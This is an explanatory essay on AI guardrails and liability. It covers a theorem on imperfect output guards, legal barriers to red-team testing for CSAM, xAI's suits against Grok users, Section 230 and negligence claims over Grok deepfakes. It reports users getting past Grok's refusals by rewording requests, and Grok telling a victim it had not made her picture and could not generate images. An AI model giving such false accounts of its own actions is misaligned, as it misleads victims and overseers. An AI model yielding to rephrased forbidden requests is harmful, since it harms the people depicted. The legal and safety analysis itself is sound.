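In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in November that, for some policies, no guardrail that inspects a language model's output can be perfect. In their theorem, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that looks at the prompt and the output and then blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

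The theorem concerns a model that can produce every possible finite text. A perfect guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is "decidable", meaning that some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

If an algorithm can decide whether any given text violates the policy, the guard can run it. To prove the converse, suppose a perfect guard exists. Given any text, a computer can search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that produces the text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. The computer then runs the guard on the prompt and the text, and the guard's verdict is always right. This procedure decides whether any text violates the policy, so the policy is decidable.

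A program can check for banned phrases by searching for them, but no program can always tell whether another program would ever perform some harmful action. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. We can build a program that runs any given program in a simulation, where it can do no damage, and performs a harmful action only if the simulation stops. The new program is harmful exactly when the original one stops, so a perfect filter for harmful programs would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

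If the policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly classify every text under it, then every guard gets infinitely many texts wrong. If a guard made only fifty mistakes, a programmer could add a list of fifty corrections and have a perfect guard, which is impossible. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

"Infinitely many" counts possible texts, not how often users encounter them. Amer and colleagues show that good average performance is always possible in principle. A guard could use a finite list of texts that covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use, passing the permitted texts on the list and blocking everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. There is no general method for making such lists when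 the policy is undecidable, but the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

Real systems also violate the theorem's main assumption. If a chatbot's answers have a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, though astronomically large, so a perfect guard exists in principle. The same is true for pictures with a fixed number of pixels and colours. But a filter still can't recognise every illegal nude, because two identical pictures can differ in legality if only one of the people shown consented, and no filter can determine consent from the pixels.

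A guardrail that works well on average can still fail against people who look for its weaknesses. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss. If a fraction α of uses come from an adversary who gets forbidden output past the guardrail with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With one adversary in 1,000 uses, a one-in-ten chance of success and a loss of £10,000, that is at least £1 per use, however well the guardrail works for everyone else.

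The theorem also doesn't rule out perfect control of actions. If an AI agent can affect the world only through commands that a monitor sees and can stop, the monitor can block every command on a list of harmful ones and nothing else. It only has to recognise the next command, not predict what a program will do.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs specify a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system "never" produce something. Such a rule can at least be tested. They also rightly reject using their result as an excuse. A theorem about the hardest cases does not excuse a company whose chatbot digitally undressed strangers when users simply asked, because those requests were among the easiest to block.

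### When the test itself is a crime

All of this applies only if testers may lawfully obtain the output they are looking for. For CSAM, this is often illegal. The direct test is to ask the model for an abuse image, and if the model produces one, the tester has made an illegal image.

US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and it makes no exception for safety research. It offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This suits a person who comes across such material by accident, but it covers only possession, so it would not cover a red team's repeated attempts to produce the material.

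The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect testers from prosecution if they met certain conditions. The hard part for lawmakers would be deciding who may test, which computers they may use, who reviews the results and how soon the images must be deleted. If the rules are too loose, a collector of abuse images could pose as a researcher. A federal exemption might still leave testers exposed to state CSAM laws unless Congress overrode them.

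In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government conceded that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Internet Watch Foundation also said in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers risked committing an offence if they inadvertently created criminal images.

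The government responded with an amendment to a policing bill, which Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented to the House of Lords in November 2025 (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to create defences for authorised testers who investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or who test whether it could be used that way. The offences these defences could cover include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could check a product for nudification as well as for CSAM. They also include a new offence of possessing a CSAM image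 generator, because testers can't examine such a tool without having a copy.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government wanted the details in regulations, which it can change faster than an Act as the technology develops. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation.

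Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it contains only the power to make regulations. A British red team gets no new protection until those regulations exist and a minister has authorised the team. The new offence concerning CSAM image generators was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. Section 111 permits testing but does not require any company to do it. Some campaigners said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that the government needed to go further.

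Without such protection, companies have to rely on indirect evidence, starting with the training data. OpenAI searches its datasets for CSAM and other material that sexualises children, removes what it finds and reports confirmed CSAM to the authorities. Testers can also check whether the model will make sexual pictures of adults and whether it can draw realistic children in ordinary settings. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. This test shows the danger without producing the image, but it doesn't measure how often the combination would get past the filters.

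Companies can also test the filters separately from the generator. Testers can send thousands of forbidden requests to a filter that checks requests before generation, without producing any images, as long as they keep the generator switched off. Filters for finished images are harder to test because testers need real abuse material, which few organisations may lawfully hold. App makers can get much of this filtering technology from specialists. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs them to lists of digital fingerprints from the American clearing house and the Internet Watch Foundation, and to classifiers for new material from Google and from Thorn, a child-protection charity. OpenAI also has its own classifier, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate technical report on it.

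These tests can show that each part works, but they cannot give an attack success rate for the whole product. OpenAI says in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but the card has only one row for sexual content and gives no failure rate for sexual images of children.

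## Is misuse the user's responsibility alone?

Determined attackers have got past every guardrail tested so far, so AI companies tend to argue that the law should hold the person who did so liable. The argument has force. A man who uploads a photograph of a neighbour's child and asks for a sexual picture has chosen both the victim and the crime, while the company knows nothing about him or the child. He intends the harm, and if he rewords a refused request until it works, he also knows that the system was meant to stop him.

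Most laws on fake sexual images follow this reasoning. They typically penalise the people who use the tools, not the toolmakers, as Fortune (2026) notes. Texas went somewhat further in 2025, but a company's liability there still depends on what it knows about the particular image. The owner of a website or app can owe damages to the person depicted only if the owner knew that the person had not consented or failed to take the image down promptly when told about it.

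The argument also draws on how the law treats makers of general tools. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) calls it a well-established principle that companies are not liable for what third parties do with lawfully marketed products. A camera maker, for example, is not normally liable for a blackmailer's photographs. xAI puts Grok in the same class, calling it a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (quoted in Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*).

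The comparison with a camera suits some AI products better than others. A camera maker cannot see what its customers photograph, whereas xAI receives every request made to Grok, generates every image on computers it controls, and can refuse. A developer that has published a model's weights is much more like the camera maker because it cannot see or stop what people do with their copies, though it did choose to publish the weights. Tran adds that the product's design and the user's input jointly produce a generative model's output, which makes it hard to say where the user's part ends.

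Holding the company liable could also harm lawful users. Even an accurate filter can block more lawful requests than illegal ones. If the company could be sued over each illegal request its filter missed, while lawful users it refused could only complain, it would have a strong incentive to make the filter stricter. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Mike Masnick makes a related objection to Minnesota's law against nudification apps, which he considers too broad.

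How much lawful use blocking would prevent depends on the request. Users claimed to be the person pictured in only 3.7% of the cases of intimate Grok imagery that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Others may have had permission without mentioning it, but blocking such requests would probably have inconvenienced few people with a good reason to make them. The objection is stronger for computer security, where many people have to ask alarming questions as part of their job.

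### What the White House proposed

The Trump administration took up the user-responsibility argument in the legislative framework the White House published on 20 March 2026. In it, the administration asks Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted in full by Fox News). The framework would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that "would be lawful if performed without AI".

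"Penalize" clearly covers fines, but it is unclear whether it also covers compensation that a victim wins under ordinary negligence law. The framework would keep generally applicable state laws that protect children and consumers, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, and a victim could argue that negligence law is one of them. The sentence also mentions only developers. xAI develops Grok and offers it to the public, so it would claim the protection, but a separate company that builds an app on someone else's model might not get it.

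Tran sees a further difficulty in deciding what counts as a third party's conduct. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and an operator without one has broken the law whatever its users do. If a state instead required companies to keep monitoring their users and adapt their safeguards as patterns of misuse changed, a company could argue that the state was really punishing it for what its users did. Tran thinks states may respond by writing narrower laws, which could make the laws more precise or limit what they try to achieve.

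The framework is advice to Congress and changes no law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected the same day in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) that the framework "would promote corporate interests over the public interest". By the autumn, members of Congress had drafts that would instead increase AI firms' liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, as the White House does, but also to put a duty of care on AI firms. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

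### xAI's suits against its users

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced. Microsoft brought a somewhat similar case in 2024, but against a group it accused of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator. Tech Brew found no evidence that Harwood hacked anything.

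According to xAI's complaint, Harwood used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 to upload ordinary photographs of adults and children and ask for sexual versions. One allegedly showed a fully dressed girl of about ten or eleven. Grok refused on "numerous occasions", as Moon quotes the complaint, and Harwood kept changing his wording. South Carolina has separately charged him with eight counts of sexually exploiting minors. Those charges and xAI's account of what he did with Grok are still only allegations.

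xAI is suing for breach of contract. Its terms forbid users to sexualise children or to undress real people in pictures, and they contain an indemnity, which is a promise by the user to cover the company's legal losses. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reprints the clause. It covers any claim "arising out of or in any way related to" a person's use of the service, the outputs, or a breach of the terms. xAI wants the court to declare that Harwood broke the terms and to make him pay the company's costs if his alleged victims sue it. It also asks for a permanent ban on his using Grok and for damages of an unspecified amount. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, quotes the company's complaint that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

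Read literally, the clause would apply even to a user who had broken no rule but whose picture led to a lawsuit. However, it binds only xAI and the user, so a victim can still sue xAI. If she wins, xAI must pay her and then try to recover the money from the user.

The indemnity clause fits poorly with the claim that only users are responsible, because a company that could never be liable to victims would have much less need of an indemnity. xAI could fairly answer that even a hopeless lawsuit costs money to defend. But if a court did find xAI negligent, the clause might not help it. Texas courts generally refuse to make one party pay for the other's negligence unless the contract says so expressly, and the clause does not mention negligence. In July, Masnick found no sign that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI, so the court may not need to decide the point soon.

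In August xAI sued a second user, Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, whom police had arrested on 10 June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026) records the allegation that he fed Grok photographs of a ten-year-old client and other minors, and that police found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) reports that he faces more than 200 charges and describes xAI's suit as one for breach of its terms. According to Schonauer's *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), xAI argues that Bloodworth is responsible for the resulting material.

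Victims' claims were already under way in Arkansas. The first family had sued xAI by 23 July, and on 14 August Potts Law Firm (2026) announced a fourth suit, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy. xAI could invoke its indemnity against Bloodworth for these claims.

Neither case had a reported ruling by early December 2026. A reader who commented on Masnick's article suggested that Harwood might never contest the suit. He has eight criminal charges to deal with, and anything he said in the civil case could hurt him in the criminal one. If he doesn't contest it, xAI could win by default without any argument over whether a company can enforce such an indemnity against a consumer.

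### Did the users agree to the terms?

An indemnity binds only someone who accepted the contract. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Grok user Austin Skaggs brought a proposed class action accusing xAI of disclosing users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked to move the case to Texas, where its terms require people to sue. Skaggs replied that he had never been given proper notice of any terms. On 13 August 2026, Beth Labson Freeman, a federal judge in California, held that he had not accepted xAI's terms.

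PPC Land describes the ruling in detail. American courts sort online terms by how the user accepts them. They routinely enforce "clickwrap" terms, which the user accepts by ticking a box or pressing a button marked "I agree", but generally not "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link that the user need never open. Grok used a form in between, called "sign-in wrap", in which a line of text states that users agree to the terms by signing up or sending a message. In California, such terms bind a user who has not actually noticed them only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user does something that unambiguously shows agreement.

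Grok's sign-up screen had four buttons for different ways to open an account, followed by a line for existing users and then empty space. The notice was at the very bottom, in light grey on black with white links. The judge reasoned that someone who had picked a button had little reason to read on. On the chat screen, the text box was in the top third of the page and the notice was again at the bottom, this time with links that were not underlined. The judge accepted that Skaggs should have expected some terms to apply, because he had opened an account he did not need and used it repeatedly for sensitive questions, but xAI still had to show him the terms properly.

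The indemnity is in the same terms of service as the clause about Texas, so a user who saw the same screens as Skaggs could argue that he never agreed to indemnify anyone. Harwood may have seen similar screens, because Skaggs signed up in September 2025 and Harwood's alleged uploads began that December. xAI would also have to show which version of the terms Harwood accepted, because a new version took effect in April 2026, after the conduct xAI complains of.

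Other Grok users' contracts may still be enforceable. The ruling concerned one man and one clause under California contract law, and it does not bind the Texas judge who has Harwood's case. Courts have enforced similar clauses in other cases against xAI or X Corp. In one, the links were blue and placed between the buttons, where people would see them.

In another case, the user, Ashley St. Clair, admitted having seen the terms. St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued xAI in New York over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. xAI sued her back in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms by suing in the wrong place. St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that in August xAI was still asking the Texas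 court to let its suit continue. The dispute is about where to sue, but it shows xAI using its terms against someone who says she is a victim.

xAI can easily fix this for future users by making them tick a box to accept its terms. It can also argue that users know making CSAM is a crime without being told so in terms of service, and the criminal law applies to Harwood whatever he clicked. In many states, a company that has compensated a victim can also seek a contribution from another wrongdoer without having a contract with them. An inconspicuous notice could therefore defeat the contract claim xAI has brought, but it would not relieve Harwood of responsibility.

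None of this helps the company against people who never used its products. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people over sexualised Grok images. xAI says three of them accepted X's updated terms by each pressing a "Got it" button twice. Their lawyers dispute that this amounted to agreement. The fourth is a woman whose father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and nobody alleges that she used X. In September the court refused to pause the case or send it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

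### Offenders whom nobody can find, or who cannot pay

If only the user is liable, a victim gets nothing when the user has no money or nobody can identify them. xAI's complaint against Harwood gives some idea of how often offenders are caught. The company said that between the start of 2026 and mid-July it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests".

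That is one arrest for every 302 reports, or one for every 214 suspended accounts. These ratios don't mean that more than 99% of offenders escape, because several reports or accounts can belong to one person, some suspensions may have had nothing to do with a crime, and police often take months to make an arrest. Still, a victim whose remedy depends on finding the user has reason to worry, and xAI is known to have sued only two people for making such images.

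Finding the user may not be enough to recover the full damages. Suppose a court awarded a victim $1 million against xAI, and the user who made the images could pay only $50,000. Even with a perfectly enforceable indemnity from the user, xAI would lose $950,000. If the user alone had been liable, the victim would have borne that loss instead.

A company can answer that a criminal's inability to pay does not make anyone else guilty. If a bank robber has spent the money, the bank cannot make the manufacturer of his car repay it. On this view, the state should compensate victims whose attackers cannot pay, and the company should help police find the attackers, as xAI says it does.

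One of the suits against xAI disputes that last part. According to Michigan Public (2026), the complaint alleges that the stepfather of a Wyoming woman used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images and that the company failed to report him adequately. By Techdirt's account of the allegation, xAI sent a report in February but attached only the original photograph. When police asked for the generated images and for the IP address information that could have identified him, xAI allegedly did not respond. If the plaintiffs prove this, the total of 73,604 reports will be weaker evidence in xAI's favor, because a report without the evidence may not help police much.

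### Crimes that a company could foresee

When a user deliberately commits a crime with an AI system, the company can argue that the crime breaks the chain of causation between its product and the victim's injury, so that in law the user alone caused the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but a company is in a weaker position when the crime is the very danger it should have guarded against. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk may be liable for a theft from one of its rooms, even though someone else committed it.

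xAI could hardly say that sexual misuse of Grok was unthinkable. Its own risk assessment mentioned images for sexual exploitation, and it sold a mode for sexual content. The two states that sued in November allege that this "spicy mode" was built to produce nudity, as the headline of AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) puts it. Masnick has long argued that users, and not platforms, should be liable for what users do. Yet he objects to the suit against Harwood, because xAI's complaint leaves out the company's part in building and promoting the feature.

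The companies reasonably reply that foreseeing misuse should not be enough to make them liable. Anyone who sells photo-editing software knows that some customer will eventually make something vile with it. If that knowledge were enough, no general tool would be safe to sell. So a court has to look at what the company did about the danger as well as whether it foresaw it. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that, according to xAI, Harwood used "misleading prompts" to get round built-in safeguards.

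The argument that misuse is the user's responsibility is fair if the safeguards were reasonable and the user needed some ingenuity to beat them. It is weaker if the user only had to rephrase the request a few times, since that's the first thing most people try after a refusal. Tran thinks courts can probably handle such cases with existing law on design defects and foreseeable misuse, but that design failures will get harder to tell from unexpected use as a model's output depends more on long conversations.

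### Who can change the tool

A judgment against Harwood might stop Harwood and deter a few others, but only xAI can change Grok for all of its users. In January, after xAI blocked requests to put real people in bikinis, @Grok stopped responding to most of them. No plausible number of lawsuits against individual users would have had that effect so quickly.

xAI's account of Harwood's conduct also raises a question about its own. If Grok refused him on numerous occasions, then the system had recognised, at least some of the time, that he was asking for something forbidden. A string of refused requests for sexual pictures of a child is a strong reason to close an account, and xAI was in a position to see it long before the police or the victims could. Yet the alleged uploads went on for ten weeks, five of them after the company announced its technical limits on 14 January. It is possible that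 xAI had banned him once already, which would explain the second account.

The company replies that it does change the tool. It says that classifiers now check every prompt and every finished picture, and it has suspended tens of thousands of accounts. It can also point out that people come back under new names, that no filter catches everything, and that each tightening of the rules burdens some lawful users. These are good reasons not to hold a company liable for every picture that gets past its filters, but they don't excuse it from taking precautions that were easy and available, such as acting on its own system's refusals.

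Holding the company liable would not excuse the user. South Carolina can convict Harwood if the charges are true, and a civil court can still consider whether xAI should have stopped him sooner.

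## Can victims and states sue an AI company in the United States?

A jury will consider xAI's conduct only if the case survives the company's early attempts to have it dismissed. An online company's strongest argument for dismissal is usually Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". If a stranger libels a woman on Facebook, she can therefore sue the stranger but not Facebook.

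The Act defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing the information. Because of the words "in part", the same content can have several creators. If Facebook had helped to write the libel, the victim could sue Facebook as well.

Under the usual test, a service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set out this test in 2008 in a case against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers by making the questions compulsory, so the site lost its protection for them. It kept its protection for an open comments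 box, where users wrote whatever they liked.

### Whose picture is it?

xAI can argue that a fake nude is the user's content. The user chose the victim, supplied her photograph and asked for her clothes to come off, and Grok merely carried out the instruction, as photo-editing software would. Courts have often protected "neutral tools" that users turn to bad ends, which is presumably why xAI calls Grok one.

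The victim can reply that the unlawful part of the picture came from Grok. Her photograph showed her dressed, and the prompt may have been five words long. xAI's model generated the naked body, including its pose, lighting and skin. When the picture came from @Grok, xAI also posted it from its own account.

The victim seems to have the stronger argument under the 2008 test, because the fabricated body is what makes the picture harmful. The purpose of Section 230 also supports the victim. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) recounts that Congress was worried about services that removed some of their users' offensive posts and then became liable for the ones they missed. Those services were handling large amounts of material that other people wrote, whereas xAI's model makes each picture itself.

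Still, the argument for xAI has some merit. A model adds something to nearly everything it produces, and if any addition were enough to remove a company's protection, even correcting a user's spelling would remove it. The material-contribution test avoids that result only if courts ask whether what the model added was unlawful.

### Two rulings about Facebook advertisements

The closest decisions so far concern fraud. Scammers bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling their own shares. Two groups of people sued Meta, which owns both services, and Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided both cases on 24 March 2026. Goldman quotes the rulings at length in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

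In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used generative AI to write some of the false text and make some of the images. Meta invoked Section 230, but the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He accepted that the tool would never have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". A user's prompt to Grok is much like the scammers' input.

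In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the scammers' advertisements to more people. The judge dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and Meta's tools for spreading the advertisements were content-neutral.

xAI's lawyers will like the reasoning in *Suddeth*, since the choice to undress a particular woman is also the user's alone. But Meta had only distributed the advertisements in that case, whereas Grok makes the picture. *Bouck* is the better comparison, although it was a ruling on allegations and the plaintiffs had not yet proved that Meta's AI wrote anything.

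On 11 June the judge dismissed *Bouck* after all, because a federal statute bars most class actions under state law about false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta created the false statements, but the same argument brought their case under that statute. Goldman calls this a "switcheroo" and thinks it is common in the Ninth Circuit. Victims of fake nudes don't face this particular problem, because no securities law applies to them and the claim that xAI created the pictures helps most of their case.

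Other courts have interpreted Section 230 differently. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two rulings from 2024. One held that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In the other, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and some neighbouring areas, held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations of a dangerous "challenge" video to a child. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, *Suddeth* might have been decided the other way.

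### Why the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Meta matters

In *California v. Meta*, decided on 10 August 2026, thousands of plaintiffs, including many states, accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to young people. The case does not involve AI output. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed. Meta appealed at once, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face the lawsuit at all, a right it would lose if the case went to trial.

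The appeals court disagreed. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, which gives a defendant a reason to win the case, rather than an immunity from suit, which would spare it the trial itself. A company that loses on Section 230 must therefore normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. A trial judge can still permit an earlier appeal.

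This ruling considerably helps anyone suing xAI in a federal court in California. If the judge rejects a Section 230 defence, the case moves on to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. A victim could then ask for the prompts, the record of earlier refusals and the company's internal safety tests, and xAI would have a stronger reason to settle. The ruling doesn't make the Section 230 defence itself any easier to defeat.

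The court also repeated that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would oblige a company to monitor third-party content. A claim that X Corp. should have searched X for fake nudes that users had uploaded is therefore much weaker than a claim that xAI should not have generated them. The table shows how Section 230 might apply to different complaints about Grok.

| What the plaintiff complains about | Whose content it arguably is | How Section 230 might apply |
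|---|---|---|
| Grok generates a fake nude | xAI's, made from the user's photograph and prompt | No protection if courts follow *Bouck* |
| @Grok posts the picture on X | xAI's, since it operates the account | A weak defence for xAI |
| A user saves the picture and posts it on X | The user's, and perhaps xAI's | A fairly strong defence for X Corp. as host |
| X recommends the user's post to other people | The user's, though the recommendation may be X Corp.'s | Protected under *Suddeth*; doubtful in the Third Circuit |
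| The company tells customers that Grok is safe | The company's own statement | No protection |

Most of this is prediction. Crowell & Moring call Section 230's application to generative output "an issue of first impression", meaning that courts have no settled precedent to follow. No appeals court is known to have decided whether the law protects a company from liability for what its model generates, and no reported decision addresses that question for a sexual image of a real person. Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law, so it cannot block a federal prosecution over CSAM.

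### The women's class action

The first test may be a suit that a woman in Denmark, South Carolina, filed against xAI in federal court in San José on 23 January 2026. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), she alleges that she posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January and woke the next morning to find that Grok had used it to make and publish a picture of her in a revealing bikini. By her account, she reported the picture to X several times a day, and X at first refused to remove it. When she complained to Grok, it replied that it had not made the picture and could not generate images, but it called what had happened to her "invasive". X took the picture down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

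Doe wants to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in sexualised or revealing deepfakes without their consent. She brings eleven claims, among them negligence, design defect, defamation and several kinds of invasion of privacy. She sued only xAI and left out X Corp., which keeps the case focused on making the pictures and away from hosting them. (A separate proposed class action, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), has minors among its plaintiffs and now also names Stability AI.)

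No ruling on the merits of Doe's claims had been reported by early December 2026. The September decision that kept a Grok class action in San José addressed where and when to litigate, not whether xAI did anything wrong. The analysis below therefore applies ordinary negligence and product liability law to Doe's unproven allegations.

### Did xAI owe her a duty?

To win a negligence claim, Doe has to prove four elements: a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, a causal link between the breach and the injury, and harm that the law compensates.

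American law generally requires people to take reasonable care, but doesn't require them to protect strangers from third parties. A passer-by who watches a mugging has no legal duty to help the victim. The exception is a "special relationship", such as that between a hotel and its guests. Doe had no such relationship with xAI, the company that trained Grok, and xAI can argue that her complaint is really about its failure to stop somebody else from harming her.

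She answers that xAI acted by building an image editor, connecting it to a social network, and editing and publishing her photograph. The judge in *Bouck* accepted a similar argument. The plaintiffs did not need to plead a special relationship because they alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle" while fraudsters used its services.

Foreseeability also bears on duty, where predictable misuse helps the victim most. Doe alleges that X was already full of sexual deepfakes in 2023, and that in August 2025 a reporter using Grok's "spicy" mode got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Two weeks before the mode's launch, an xAI employee had written that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. If Doe can prove this, xAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the events of December. California makes a similar argument about foreseeable harm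 in its suit against OpenAI over hacking.

Some victims can also allege that xAI knew about them in particular. Ashley St. Clair alleges that Grok kept making sexual pictures of her after she had publicly told it that she did not consent, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. It may be hard to establish that a message to a chatbot gives notice to the company behind it. But the judge in *Bouck* rejected a related excuse, writing that Meta had chosen to have software review its advertisements and so could not claim to have had "no idea what was going on". Goldman objects that the judge did not address the hard question of when a machine's processing should count as a company's knowledge.

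After January, xAI could hardly deny having notice. The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) reports that state attorneys general warned the company that its ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug".

### What would a careful company have done?

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. American lawyers often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. It is careless to omit a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

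B < P × L

Suppose a filter on requests to undress people would cost $1 million a year, including the cost of wrongly refusing some lawful requests. If it would stop 20,000 pictures that cause an average of $500 of harm each, it would prevent $10 million of harm, and leaving it out would be careless. If a second filter would cost another $1 million but stop only 400 more pictures, it would prevent $200,000 of harm, and a careful company could leave it out. All these figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to price this kind of humiliation. The formula explains how a company can lose a case over a missing filter without being liable for every picture that gets past a good one.

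Doe's complaint lists precautions that she says are standard among xAI's competitors, including removing sexual material from the training data, red teaming, filtering prompts, and using a classifier to check each finished picture. She also quotes Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI attaches to every request. Under that prompt, Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions overrode it. In a separate safety prompt, xAI told Grok not to create CSAM but, according to Doe, did not mention deepfakes of adult women.

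The system prompt is probably her best evidence of breach. Adding a few sentences to it would have cost almost nothing, so the burden in Hand's formula is tiny. Those instructions might not have worked very well, since users can often get around them, but a company that never instructed its model not to undress real people will find it difficult to argue that it took every reasonable step.

Evidence of what competitors do is helpful but not conclusive. A court can find a whole industry careless, and xAI can point out that OpenAI's own safeguards let some forbidden pictures through in tests. Doe also alleges that xAI did no appropriate red teaming, which is more than she can know at this stage. The companies told the Canadian privacy commissioner that they had filters on prompts and outputs, so the parties may end up arguing about how good those filters were.

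Doe's most obvious evidence is that xAI blocked most bikini requests to @Grok within two weeks of her picture. But federal courts do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. She could use the block only for another purpose, such as showing that it was feasible if xAI disputes that. The rule doesn't help xAI against people injured after the January changes, because those improvements came before their injuries.

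### Was there a safer design?

For her design-defect claim, Doe has to show that Grok is a product and that it was unreasonably dangerous. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat words and pictures as products, because that could create strict liability for the ideas in a book. In 2025, in a case about the chatbot app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Doe's claims about missing filters and automatic public posting fit the first category reasonably well.

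Which state's law applies could then make a large difference. Doe relies on California law, with South Carolina law as a fallback. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the company then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In South Carolina, the plaintiff must identify a feasible safer design. California law is therefore much more favorable to Doe, because the company has nearly all the technical evidence.

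She describes several alternatives in any case. xAI could have required consent before putting a real person in a sexualised picture, stopped @Grok from posting edited photographs in public, or let the person in a picture have @Grok's post deleted. The last two have the advantage of not depending on a classifier to recognise every bad request. A private picture can still do harm, but the more than a hundred people who saw Doe's picture on X would not have seen it there. A working deletion button might have spared her most of the three days.

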